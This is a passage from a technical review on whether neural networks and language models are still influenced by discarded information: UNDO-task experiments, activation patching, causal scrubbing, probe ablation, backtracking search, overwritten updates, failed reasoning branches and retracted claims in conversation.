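The rate could also be the share of right answers that do change when the first bit changes. A toggling model would then score zero, close to the reported 2.17 per cent. But a rate that low would mean the first bit had almost no influence on the right answers, which would not support the claim that the model can still access its history. The rule that picks the less common bit would also score zero. Whenever it is right, the first bit belongs to the minority, so inverting that bit only enlarges the majority and the rule's answer stays the same.

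A third possibility is that Zhou changed one of the older discarded bits, which lay deep in the stack before the UNDOs, and counted how often the answer changed. A low rate would fit toggling, but it would also fit many other rules, and it wouldn't show whether the model stored the first bit.

The conclusion is that the model toggles and that its storage is intact, and under each of these definitions the 2.17 per cent fails to support at least one of those claims. Zhou links to the experiment's code, which could show which definition applies. The claim about storage would still need more evidence, because the rate covers only correct answers, and lost information is most likely to show up in the sequences the model got wrong. A model may also store a bit without using it, which no test on inputs can detect.

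### What the experiment does establish

These two models didn't fully learn the UNDO task in 100 epochs, although the same architectures learned the plain flip-flop perfectly, at least on short sequences, in 25 epochs or fewer. The two-layer model also can't reliably undo ten writes. A model that had learned the stack rule to a depth of eleven would have scored 100 per cent on the pressure test.

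If the test altered only discarded values, the 210 sequences in which the answer changed are direct evidence of error, because the model was wrong on every altered copy of them. This holds for every option in the table of possible changes, and it means that discarded values influence the model's output. How the model uses those values is still unknown.

Zhou presents the result mainly as a failure of learning, but the experiment can't rule out a lack of capacity, since the theoretical guarantee that a solution exists may not apply to Mamba-2. The claimed advantage of two layers over one is also uncertain. Two layers did better in every comparison, but each model had only one seed, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

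Zhou also suggests that a model that toggles would misread corrections in conversation, treating a withdrawn statement as meaning the opposite. This doesn't follow from the results, because the models processed only short strings of bits, where the opposite of a value is always the only other value, and the evidence that they toggled is weak.

### Reruns that would settle more

The most informative next test requires no new training if Zhou kept the model's weights. With the sequence length fixed and no bits attached to ignores, the pressure test's eleven writes allow only 2,048 versions. A tester could run all of them, which would remove sampling error and guarantee balanced bits. The tester could also measure how much each of the eleven bits affects the answer, and in which direction.

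The tester could do the same for every number of UNDOs from one to ten, always with one more write than UNDOs. That makes 4,092 sequences in total, a tiny amount of computation for a model of this size. The accuracy for each number of UNDOs would help separate the candidates:

- The toggle and recency rules are right half the time throughout, and differ in how often their answers equal the last written bit.
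- The two-bit memory is right every time after one UNDO and half the time after two or more.
- A tally that overshoots should do well after one UNDO and fall below 50 per cent as the run gets longer.

These results would show whether the 41 per cent reflects a rule the model uses throughout or something that happens only after long runs.

Other questions require training new models. Repeating the experiment with more seeds, and with the larger widths and higher learning rates that worked for nested brackets, would take the least compute. If some of these Mamba-2 models learned the task, that would show that the shared gate does not prevent a solution in general. If all of them failed, the next step would be to train the original Mamba, which has separate gates, at the same sizes. Success there would suggest that the shared gate is the main obstacle, though it would not prove that Mamba-2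 cannot express a solution.

Zhou proposes gradually increasing the number of UNDOs during training, which would penalise shortcuts more often, but warns that many consecutive UNDOs might make training unstable. A useful version of this experiment would vary the share of reads that follow an UNDO separately from the maximum stack depth. A model with a two-bit memory should improve only when training includes deeper rollbacks, because it would learn nothing new from additional isolated UNDOs.

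Mamba-3 is a good way to test the structural explanation. Lahoti and colleagues built two nearly identical versions, with and without input-dependent rotations, and only one has a simple way to toggle. If both versions made the same kinds of error after training on the UNDO task, a built-in preference for changing signs would be an unlikely cause. Training a transformer on the same data would help show whether the errors are specific to state space models or common to networks that rarely see deep rollbacks in training.

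## Repeating the test on a model's internal activations

Changing a discarded value in the input doesn't show how the value affects the answer. An experimenter can learn more by making the change inside the network, using activations from the other member of the pair.

### Activation patching

Researchers call this *activation patching*, and it takes three runs of the model. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) uses the example prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter saves the activations from the first prompt (the clean run), then runs the model on the second prompt (the corrupted run). The third run repeats the second prompt but replaces one activation, at a chosen layer and position, with the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the copied activation carries information that the answer depends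 on.

For a task with answers 0 and 1, let L be the logit for 0 minus the logit for 1. If x is the clean sequence and x′ the corrupted one, the *normalised logit difference* is

NLD = (L(patched) − L(x′)) / (L(x) − L(x′)).

It is 0 if the copied activation has no effect and 1 if it moves the logits all the way to their values in the clean run. A negative value means the activation moves the logits in the opposite direction.

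The table gives invented values of L for Zhou's example sequence (write 1, write 0, ignore, write 1, UNDO, ignore, read) and two paired copies of it.

| Sequence | Correct answer | L under the stack rule | L under the toggle rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Discarded bit changed (step 4 writes 0) | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Live bit changed (step 2 writes 1) | 1 | −4 | 4 |

For a network that follows the stack rule, the original is the clean sequence and the version with the live bit changed is the corrupted one. If copying one layer's activation at the UNDO raises L from −4 to 2, the NLD is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. That activation therefore carries most of the live bit's effect, enough to change the answer from 1 to 0. In a toggling network, patching between the first two sequences traces the discarded bit instead. Repeating the patch at every layer and position shows the bit's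 route from step 4 to the read.

If the network handles the discarded pair correctly, L is the same for both sequences and the formula divides zero by zero. A small gap makes the score misleading. If L is 4.0 for one sequence and 3.6 for the other, an activation that moves L by only 0.3 also scores 0.75. Dividing by the live pair's gap of 8 instead gives about 0.04, which better reflects how little the discarded bit matters.

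Copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one shows whether it is enough to restore the answer, while copying in the other direction shows whether the answer depends on it. The two results can differ, for example when another component compensates for the replaced activation.

Copying too much makes the result trivial. After an UNDO, a recurrent network's answer depends on the past only through the memory it passes on (which in Mamba includes the last few inputs to its convolution), so copying all of that memory must reproduce the other run's answer, whatever rule the network follows. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, used a similar case to check the method. In a pre-trained Mamba with 24 blocks, copying the last block's output at the position of the answer had to recover 100 per cent of the gap, and it did. Copying the output one block earlier recovered 97.5 per cent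 on parity, which is more informative because the last block still had access to the corrupted history at every other position.

### Causal scrubbing

Patching shows where a bit matters. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a more general method, which tests a complete hypothesis about how a network produces some behaviour. The hypothesis is a simple diagram of the computation, with each step matched to a part of the network. It implies that two kinds of replacement should leave the behaviour intact:

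- An activation that supposedly represents some quantity can come from any other input for which that quantity has the same value.
- An activation that the hypothesis calls irrelevant can come from any input at all.

For instance, if a component only checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3, its activations on an input starting with 5 and an input starting with 8 should be interchangeable. The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows, randomly choosing the inputs that supply the replacement activations. If performance falls, the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete.

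The replacement activations come from real inputs because the hypothesis is only that the component carries no information relevant to the behaviour. Setting the activations to zero would test whether the network can do without the component, and may put the network in a condition that never occurs in normal use.

Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. A hypothesis about what three attention heads (separate attention units within a layer) contribute to the output recovered 93 per cent of performance, so it was nearly right. Adding claims about how two of the heads get their information reduced this to 88 per cent. Adding claims about only the third head reduced it to 84 per cent, and adding both sets of claims reduced it to 72 per cent, so the detailed hypothesis left out something that the network uses.

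*Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes the first kind of replacement as a swap between inputs that have the same value for a high-level variable. For the stack rule, that variable is the whole stack. After the UNDO in Zhou's example, the replacement activations can therefore come from any history of the same length that leaves 1, 0 on the stack. The smallest such swap is between two histories that differ only in a discarded bit. For the toggle rule, the variable is just the current bit, so swaps are also allowed between histories with different stacks but the same current bit. A network that follows the stack rule would give wrong answers after many of those swaps, which would be evidence against the toggle hypothesis.

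A false hypothesis can pass this test if the experimenter compares only average performance. In an example from *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, the task is to say whether two bits differ. The model always returns the first bit, and the hypothesis is that it returns the second. The model is right half the time both before and after the replacements, so the hypothesis passes. The same mistake could happen with Zhou's pressure test. A network that copies the last written bit after ten UNDOs scores 50 per cent, and would still score 50 per cent if an experimenter scrubbed it on the false assumption that it copies the second write. Comparing the answers to each sequence before and after scrubbing would expose the error, because many would change.

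The method also can't distinguish between two mechanisms that compute the same result within one step of the hypothesis. For example, a step labelled "finds the top of the stack" would fit a true stack and a store with one slot for each depth equally well. Telling them apart requires a more detailed hypothesis.

### Four ways to track a rearrangement

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) compared four detailed candidates for how a model tracks state in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*. Each token in their task rearranges three or five objects, and the model must give the current order after every token. Three objects have 6 possible orders, and five have 120. The five-object version is a demanding test because many other state-tracking tasks, including the simulation of any machine with finitely many states, reduce to it. They mainly fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small pre-trained language model,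 on sequences of 100 rearrangements.

This task has no discarded values. Every rearrangement is reversible, so changing any one of them changes the final order. The two inputs in each pair therefore have different correct answers, so the normalised logit difference works without adjustment.

Every rearrangement is odd or even, depending on whether it takes an odd or even number of two-object swaps. To find the parity of the final order, a model only has to keep one bit and flip it at each odd rearrangement, which is the same computation as toggling. Knowing the parity rules out half of the possible orders.

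The two sequences in each pair differed only in the first rearrangement. The team used prefix patching, which restores the clean activations in a single layer at a time, at every position from the start up to a chosen point. As the layers combine tokens, the first token's influence moves to later positions, so deeper layers need longer prefixes. How quickly the prefix must grow depends on the algorithm.

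| Algorithm | How it works | Prefix needed to restore the answer | What probes should find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Adds one rearrangement per layer, from left to right | One position longer at each layer | The order, at a share of positions that grows steadily with depth |
| Parallel | Combines everything within a fixed number of layers | Short in the early layers, then the whole sequence | The order, at every position after those layers |
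| Associative | Merges neighbouring groups, which double in length at each layer | Twice as long at each layer | The order, at a share of positions that doubles at each layer |
| Parity-associative | Finds parity by the parallel method and the rest by the associative one | Partial recovery from the associative length, full recovery only from the whole sequence | Parity early and everywhere, the full order as in the associative case |

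Liu and colleagues use different names. Their parallel solutions, which merge neighbouring instructions in rounds, correspond to the associative algorithm here.

Li and colleagues found that every model they examined in detail matched either the associative or the parity-associative pattern, and they saw no evidence of the other two. The sequential algorithm's absence is unsurprising because it needs about one layer per rearrangement, and Pythia-160M has only twelve.

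Several kinds of evidence supported the same division into two groups. When the two final orders in a pair had the same parity, both groups showed the doubling pattern. When the parities differed, the parity-associative models showed something close to the parallel pattern, as predicted. In these models, a probe for the order of three objects gave the right answer a probability of about one third after the early layers, as expected if the activations at that point encode only the parity. Some of their early attention heads also concentrated on odd rearrangements. The most selective head did so at 90.1 per cent of the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3.3 per cent for the most selective head in an associative model.

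The two mechanisms fail differently on long sequences. Both types of model were accurate up to roughly the training length, and then their accuracy dropped abruptly. Associative models lost accuracy on parity and on the full order at the same length. Parity-associative models stayed accurate on parity for longer than on the order, and they usually lost accuracy on the order sooner than associative models did. During training, these models also learned parity across all 100 positions before they learned the order.

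Chance had a large influence on which mechanism a model learned. In some cases, two runs that learned different mechanisms differed only in the order of their training data. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, while Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they were pre-trained and the parity-associative algorithm if not. The team could also steer the outcome by adding a first stage of training. Training a new model on parity first led it to the parity-associative algorithm, and training it first to predict artificial documents with a topic structure led it to the associative one. Training it first to predict random tokens made no difference.

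The parity stage is a correct first step when the rest of the network completes the answer, but it becomes a shortcut heuristic if the second stage never develops. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports this outcome in four-layer transformers that had to give the final order of five objects without writing out intermediate steps. Some runs scored between 0.0146 and 0.0200, close to the 1/60 expected from knowing the parity and guessing the rest. The others scored between 0.0068 and 0.0096, close to the 1/120 expected from guessing alone. The models learned the parity only when they received a target at every position. Zhou's models received feedback only at reads, which is a further, though weak, reason to doubt that they learned to toggle through long runs of UNDO.

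Li and colleagues warn that their signatures are "necessary, but not sufficient". A model that uses the associative algorithm must show the doubling pattern, but another model could move information towards the last position at the same rate and combine it differently. A model may also use more than one algorithm. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports that transformers trained on the same kind of task seem to learn largely separate solutions for different sequence lengths.

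The findings also don't necessarily transfer to ordinary text. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* reports that probes at the last token predicted whether an object was in the queried box with nearly 0.9 accuracy, where chance is 0.5. When probes predicted the location of objects across all the boxes, accuracy stayed below 0.3, where chance is about 0.12. The probes also found no sign that the model computed earlier states in earlier layers, possibly because the text names each object that is moved, so the model can look the objects up instead of composing a series of changes.

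### Information the network holds but may not use

Li and colleagues supported their probes with patching. A probe without an intervention can mislead, as Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) set out to show in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They trained transformers with two layers and one attention head to predict the next symbol in strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten open at once. The models chose the right closing bracket at least 98.2 per cent of the time when the matching opening bracket was ten or more positions back.

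Probes perfectly identified the type of the bracket at the top of the stack from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Their estimates were less accurate for the current depth, which had a correlation of 0.67 with the true values, and for the distance between two brackets in the nesting structure, which had a correlation of 0.35.

The team then used *ablation*, deleting the part of each activation that lay along the directions from which a linear probe reads a quantity. These directions are weighted combinations of activations. Deleting the depth directions had almost no effect on accuracy. In the 64-dimensional activation space, deleting eight distance directions reduced accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, whereas deleting eight random ones reduced it by 48.5. Blocking attention had a much larger effect than deleting the depth or distance directions.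 At a closing bracket, the second layer directed about 98 per cent or more of its attention to the matching opening bracket. On harder versions of the task, blocking this one link reduced accuracy by 96.7 points, compared with 1.4 points for a random link.

The attention result is convincing, and the experiment is the internal equivalent of changing a live value. The matching test for a discarded value would block attention to a bracket that has already closed, which should leave accuracy unchanged. The random links probably included some to closed brackets, but the experiment didn't test those separately.

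The claim that the models don't need depth or distance is weaker. In a further experiment, the team removed the probes' directions from the vectors that the second layer uses to compute its attention scores, and attention to the correct bracket fell by 78 to 89 points. The team accepts that these directions help to direct attention. The results may conflict because the main ablations came too late in the computation. The probes read the output of the final block, and if the main ablations were also made there, the model had already attended to the bracket.

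The same study shows that deleting a direction may not remove the information it encodes. Deleting the direction for the top bracket's type from the residual stream did far less damage than blocking the link. The model's output depends on that type, and the output layer can get it only from the residual stream, so the information must have remained there in another form.

### Why the ablation studies disagree

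Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, found the opposite for depth. The task mixes several kinds of bracket that balance independently, so "( [ ) ]" is valid. A one-layer transformer has to predict every symbol that could legally come next. Singh trained a probe to read the depth of each kind of bracket, then deleted the probe's main direction from the model's activations. The share of strings with every prediction correct fell to nearly zero, while deleting random directions had no effect.

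In Singh's task, a closing bracket is legal whenever the depth for its type is above zero, so the answer depends entirely on the depths. In the task of Sharma and colleagues, the score depends on choosing the right type of closing bracket, and depth is nearly irrelevant to that choice. Removing depth information from a network could therefore have very different effects in the two tasks, even if the network represents depth equally well in both.

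Singh also deleted the direction at the end of the network and passed the result to the output layer without re-running the transformer. This shows that the output layer reads the direction, but not that the transformer used depth in any earlier step.

The measure also exaggerates the contrast, because one wrong prediction makes the whole string count as wrong. If errors were independent, 95 per cent accuracy at each of 50 positions would leave only about 8 per cent of strings correct. Accuracy per position fell much less than whole-string accuracy. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) recommends a continuous measure that has not reached its floor, along with matched controls on data not used to choose the component. Singh's random directions are a useful control, but they don't correct for the all-or-nothing score.

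Jiang identifies a problem with both studies. Deleting a probe's direction rarely deletes the information. Suppose a network stores a bit y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read y perfectly. Accuracy collapses if the rest of the network uses the first copy and stays the same if it uses the second, so neither result shows whether the network needs the bit.

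Jiang trained four-layer models with five architectures, including a transformer, Mamba and Mamba-2, on parity, rearrangements of three objects and the depth of nested brackets. After deleting one direction from the activations, Jiang trained a new probe on what remained. In 58 of 60 cases, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. On brackets, the deletion reduced the models' accuracy by close to a third, even though a probe could read the depth as well as before. This result undermines Singh's conclusion that a sharp collapse in accuracy suggests the model has no other encoding.

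A more thorough method repeatedly trains a linear probe and deletes its direction until no linear probe does better than chance. On parity and rearrangements, deleting a single direction had removed at most 4.9 per cent of accuracy. Deleting the full set removed between 78 and 98 per cent of the accuracy above chance in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture. Deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 3.9 per cent, so most of the task depended on representations that had looked unimportant when only one direction was deleted.

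The exception was Mamba on parity, with an average loss of 46 per cent and wide variation between runs. In one run, deleting 23 directions left a new probe at chance, but the model still solved the task. It may have stored the parity in a form that linear probes can't read, or obtained it by a route that avoided that layer.

The table compares the three bracket experiments.

| | Sharma and colleagues | Singh | Jiang |
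|---|---|---|---|
| Required output | Next symbol | All legal next symbols | Current depth |
| Does the score depend on depth? | Barely | Entirely | Entirely |
| What the experimenter deleted | Probe directions for depth | One direction for each depth | 32 successive probe directions |
| Where | Residual stream | Just before the output layer | First layer where depth is easy to read |
| Result | Almost no loss | Almost no fully correct strings | 83% of above-chance accuracy lost (transformer) |

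These differences are enough to explain the disagreement, even if the networks work in basically the same way. The most useful next experiment would be to apply Jiang's full deletion to Sharma and colleagues' models, once before and once after the second layer's attention. If depth helps the models find the matching bracket, only the earlier deletion should seriously harm their performance.

On brackets, full deletion reached its cap of 100 directions, out of 128 dimensions, before the probes fell to chance. Deleting even 100 random directions was destructive, so the comparison at 32 is more informative. For the UNDO task, swapping activations between paired sequences avoids much of this difficulty, because it inserts an activation that the network produced and doesn't require the experimenter to find every direction that encodes the bit.

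### Information that outlives its use

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024) presents evidence that transformers trained to predict the next token hold a belief state, a summary of the past information that matters for prediction, in a form that linear probes can read. A network can also keep a value long after correct predictions stop depending on it.

An extension of that work tested this expectation with a random "coin" that influenced the sequence for a while and then became irrelevant. A small transformer still carried the coin's outcome in its residual stream long after that point. Deleting the direction that encoded the outcome sharply increased error while the coin still mattered, but made no difference to the predictions afterward. By Jiang's argument, deleting one direction doesn't rule out all influence. A stronger check would be to compare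 the predictions after opposite outcomes of an expired coin, which is another form of the discarded-value test.

Narrowing the residual stream did not by itself remove the expired coin, probably because attention can recover the outcome from earlier tokens. With several expired coins and limited space, the narrower transformers lost the oldest first, so they seemed to discard information by age as well as by usefulness.

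Jiang similarly found that models in the bracket task kept much of a distinction that their training never rewarded. These models had to report only which of two broad groups the top bracket belonged to, not which of the four types it was. Probes could still identify the exact type up to 59.1 per cent of the time in the transformer and 50.6 per cent in Mamba, compared with 25.1 per cent by chance.

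Architecture seems to affect how much unneeded information a network keeps. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025), recurrent networks learned to report the running parity of a stream of bits, and their hidden states for equivalent histories merged during training. A transformer showed no clear merging in its hidden representations, though a similar pattern appeared in its attention. A recurrent network can't look back at earlier tokens, so keeping an expired value takes up room in its memory. To test whether a smaller memory makes a network drop such values sooner, one could train Mamba models of different widths on the UNDO task and probe each for the cancelled bit at increasing distances from the UNDO.

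## Discarded search branches and retracted information in language models

A backtracking solver makes decisions until it reaches a dead end, then returns to an earlier point, discards the whole series of decisions it made after that point, and tries something else. In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to make these decisions and tested whether abandoned branches still influenced them.

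### The state of a search

The main task was 3-SAT, a puzzle in which a solver sets each variable to true or false so that every clause on a list holds. A clause lists up to three conditions and holds if at least one is met. In the paper's example, the solver first makes v1 true. The clause "not v1, or not v2" then forces v2 to be false. The solver makes v3 true, but this breaks the clause "not v1, or v2, or not v3". The solver then backtracks and makes v3 false, which satisfies every clause.

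After the solver backtracks, v1 and v2 have the same values as before the failed attempt. But the state has changed slightly, because the solver has now tried making v3 true and failed. Phua and colleagues therefore define the state to include the alternatives already tried, along with the current assignments and the values still open to each variable. This state determines every way forward, so the right choice between continuing and backtracking depends on it alone. Here the rule is to backtrack if the state contains an exposed contradiction.

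Ordinary software works out the forced values, detects contradictions, restores the earlier state after a backtrack and writes the current state into the transformer's input. The transformer chooses the next variable and value, or backtracks. A model in the UNDO task has to restore the earlier state itself, but this transformer only has to read the current state and ignore the abandoned branches.

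### Scattered retrieval and history entanglement

The paper distinguishes two ways to fail. In *scattered retrieval*, the input contains the state, but in pieces spread over many earlier steps. For example, a model exploring a tree must determine, each time it returns to a parent node, whether it has visited all k children. If it independently retrieves each visit correctly with probability r, it answers correctly with probability r^k, which is about 53 per cent when r is 99 per cent and k is 64.

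The remedy is to list the visited children at the current step. With 64 children, this lengthened the record from 455 to 7,402 tokens. The short format also reached 99.9 per cent accuracy at that size after more training, so scattering the information slowed learning but didn't prevent it. With 128 children, even models with extra memory tokens got less than 2 per cent right.

*History entanglement* is a model's dependence on how the search reached the current state, even though the current step contains the whole state. Next-token training doesn't rule this out, and history can stand in for features of the state that a model hasn't learned to use. When Phua and colleagues gave a simple linear classifier features of the history as well as the state, its accuracy rose from 81.6 to 83.0 per cent, whereas a classifier that made full use of the state would have gained nothing.

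### Same state, different past

The transformers had six layers and about 6 million parameters. They trained on records of 5,000 solver runs on 3-SAT problems with 50 variables, which contained about 150,000 decisions in total. To test for entanglement, the team found points in different searches where the current state was the same and wrote that state in identical tokens, so only the earlier record differed.

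Across five trained models and 28,420 such pairs on 3-SAT, an ordinary transformer chose different next actions for the two members of a pair in 28.6 per cent of cases (the sensitivity rate). On a graph-colouring task with 458 pairs, the rate was 10.9 per cent. Many of the 3-SAT differences were large. The mean symmetric KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, was 1.26, while reversing a 75-to-25 preference between two actions would give at most 1.10.

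Unlike in the UNDO task, a changed answer here is not always an error, because several variables may be reasonable choices from the same state. A narrower test therefore covered only the choice between continuing and backtracking, on 1,314 states. With the full record, the ordinary transformer gave the state with a contradiction a higher backtracking score than the state without one in 94.4 per cent of comparisons. Without the earlier record, this fell to 77.2 per cent, and the model missed 99 per cent of contradictions, up from 51 per cent.

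Deleting the record is more disruptive than swapping it for another. In training, a state late in a search always came after a long record, so part of the drop may come from unfamiliar input. Swapping avoids this problem because both records come from real searches. The records may have differed in length, though, which could affect a transformer through its position encoding.

### A mask that guarantees invariance

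Phua and colleagues removed the dependence with an attention mask, a fixed rule about which positions each token can attend to. Tokens in the current step can attend only to the problem statement, some memory tokens computed from it, and earlier tokens in the same step. Position numbers also restart at each step, so they don't depend on how many steps came before.

If two histories lead to the same state, the masked transformer must give the same output for both. Its first layer receives the same visible inputs, so it computes the same activations at the current step. The second layer then receives the same inputs too, and so on up to the output. This holds for any weights, even random ones, so the model's agreement on all 28,420 pairs confirms that the code works but isn't evidence that training taught the model to ignore old branches.

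The masked model still had to learn accuracy through training, and it was no more accurate than the ordinary model when the full record was available. It missed 54 per cent of contradictions, slightly more than the ordinary model, and backtracked wrongly in 9 per cent of states without a contradiction, compared with 3 per cent for the ordinary model. Its advantage was that these error rates stayed the same without the record. Another attempt to enforce invariance, through an extra training objective, produced a model that missed every contradiction, with or without the record.

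The table shows the share of 3-SAT problems that each kind of model solved.

| Model and training data | With the full record | With the current state only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, full records | 16.5% | 4.8% |
| Masked transformer, full records | 28.9% | 93.4% |
| Ordinary transformer, 5,000 separate states | – | 69.3% |
| Ordinary transformer, 100,000 separate states | – | 93.0% |
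| Small network that reads only state features | – | 99.2% |

An ordinary transformer can therefore learn the task from examples that contain no history. The masked model's low score with the full record is puzzling, since the mask hides the old steps. Phua and colleagues attribute the low score to token positions beyond the range seen in training. But 70.3 per cent of these runs stopped at the token limit, so the limit itself may explain much of the low score.

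The mask works only if each step contains the complete state. When the team removed the variables' values from each step, the masked model solved 4.7 per cent of problems and the ordinary one 18.2 per cent, presumably because the ordinary model could recover some of the missing values from earlier steps. For the same reason, the mask would make the UNDO task impossible unless something else wrote out the full stack after every instruction, in which case the task would no longer test memory.

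Phua and colleagues suggest clearing a pretrained language model's context after each decision and then supplying the current state, but they didn't test this. Most language models still have the old material in their context, and several studies have measured its influence.

### Overwritten values

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave language models a stream of updates, such as "visual art: Pollock" and later "visual art: Basquiat", and asked for the latest value of each of 46 keys. They varied the number of updates per key from 3 to 400. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, although extra old values should not affect the answer. Most errors were old values of the same key, which suggests that the overwritten updates caused them, even without a paired sequence for comparison.

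More updates also make the input longer, so Wang and Sun ran a control that kept the input length fixed and varied how many of the 46 keys they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent with two keys to below 5 per cent with all 46. Length is therefore not the only cause of errors, but this control varied the number of answers required and left the number of old values unchanged. A cleaner control would ask about a single key and replace some of its old updates with updates to other keys.

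Telling a model to forget all previous updates to a key improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates per key, and errors clustered on the values just before the instruction. Inserting a fake exchange in which the model had already answered a question about the earlier updates worked much better. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash was as accurate after 150 updates as it normally was after 30 to 45.

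A larger study, Chattaraj and Raj's *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), tested 39 models on a similar task. Average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94 to 3 per cent as the number of values per key rose from 3 to 300. Old values of the same key made up 56.1 per cent of the errors. In another 42.5 per cent, the model gave no value, so these errors don't show that an old value influenced it.

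Claude 4.5 Opus was an exception. Its overall score corresponds to an average accuracy of about 91 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for OpenAI's o1, when averaged across the range with the number of values on a logarithmic scale. This result is evidence against Wang and Sun's suggestion that the weakness is inherent in transformers. Both studies predate the strongest current models.

### Failed branches in chains of thought

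Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer, often including approaches they try and then abandon. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) edited these abandoned branches in solutions to competition maths problems. They used 80 solutions from DeepSeek R1 and 160 from GPT-OSS 120B, all with wrong final answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked where each failed branch began.

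The team cut each solution off after its first or last failed branch, then kept the branch, removed it or replaced it with a short summary. The original model continued from each version eight times. The table shows how often it reached the right answer.

| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch removed | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
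| GPT-OSS 120B, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that failed branches bias the reasoning that follows. Removing a branch had the largest effect, but it also removes the knowledge that the approach failed, which is part of the state of a search. A summary preserves some of that knowledge, so replacing the full branch with its summary is a closer test of discarded information. This replacement still raised accuracy in all four cases, by 1.5 to 12.9 percentage points.

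The choice of solutions may exaggerate the effect. Every solution was wrong, so returning the model to an earlier point could help even if the branch's text did no harm. Removing equally long passages that were not failed branches, or editing solutions that ended correctly, would test this. Replacing a failed branch with another of similar length that reaches the same conclusion about what doesn't work would more closely resemble the test with a discarded bit.

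### Withdrawn claims in conversation

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested how language models respond when a user insists on a wrong answer and then takes it back. One question was whether toads are frogs. The correct option was that they technically are, but the user insisted with growing force that they were different species. After the user withdrew the claim or asked the model to ignore it, Shnaidman compared the probability the model assigned to the wrong option with the probability it assigned in a fresh conversation.

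The experiment tested seven open models with up to 14 billion parameters on 500 questions from each of two benchmarks. After the models were asked to ignore the earlier pressure, the average probability of the wrong option was 40.4 per cent, about 30 points higher than in a fresh conversation. In 27 per cent of cases, a model that was right in a fresh conversation was now wrong. A neutral conversation of the same length had almost no effect.

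The results varied widely between models and benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-7B on questions about common misconceptions, the probability of the wrong option rose from 9.6 to 92.6 per cent under pressure and fell back to 10.7 per cent after the request. On harder questions from many subjects, that probability rose from 8.1 to 97.1 per cent and fell only to 34.3 per cent.

Shnaidman also counted how often each remedy restored a model's original behaviour on a benchmark. An explicit retraction restored it in 2 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark, and deleting the conversation restored it in all 14. Like the attention mask, deletion produces invariance by removing the model's access to the text.

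The user's claim may not be the only cause of the lasting effect. The model had often accepted the wrong answer in its own replies, and the user's retraction didn't withdraw those. A follow-up could test this by keeping the user's messages and replacing the model's replies with neutral ones. The apparent source of a claim does seem to matter. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues that moved identical wrong claims between a model's own reasoning and messages from users, tools or stored memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims rose by 23 to 93 percentage points.

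Corrections to bookings provide a closer comparison, because the old and new values can both be plausible. Dokme and Heck also built pairs of conversations that mention the same two values and differ only in a final cue that determines which is current. Qwen-7B chose the current value in both conversations for 2.7 per cent of pairs, while Llama-70B did so for 72.1 per cent.

Dokme and Heck then blocked attention to either the old or the new mention at different points after a correction. At first, all eight models depended more on the new mention. Four turns later, four depended more on the old one, and the other four showed no clear difference. These shifts are not necessarily errors, because blocking the only mention of a value makes that value a less likely answer, even if the model represented it as out of date. The current value may also have spread to later parts of the conversation,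 which would make its original mention less important.

### When the answer should change

Invariance is the right standard only if the discarded material has no bearing on the answer. If Y is the correct answer, R the fact that someone made and withdrew a particular claim, and C everything else in the context, the condition is

P(Y | R, C) = P(Y | C).

A cancelled bit in the UNDO task should have no effect on the answer, but a retracted statement often should. "I was wrong earlier, my previous claim was incorrect" is evidence against the claim, so a careful reader should consider that option less likely than if nobody had mentioned it. Shnaidman's strict measure counts a change of more than 2.5 points in either direction as a failure to recover, so it could penalise a model for appropriately lowering the option's probability. The large increases in the wrong option's probability would still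 count as failures if the measure allowed decreases.

A withdrawn claim can also come with a reason, a source or a correction that is still useful. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), a study of models that have adopted a false answer, notes that starting a fresh conversation removes corrections along with the misleading material. A model may also abandon the false answer without returning to the correct one. It helps to record the model's new answer, because an incorrect answer doesn't always mean the model is still misled.

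A tester can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing the discarded information at random. For example, a user could tell the model that a random generator produced two four-digit locker codes, then give the first code, cancel it and give the second. Replacing the first code with a different one should leave the answer to "What is my code?" unchanged. Swapping the code is better than deleting it, because both versions of the conversation still contain a cancellation and have the same length.

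### Defining the state

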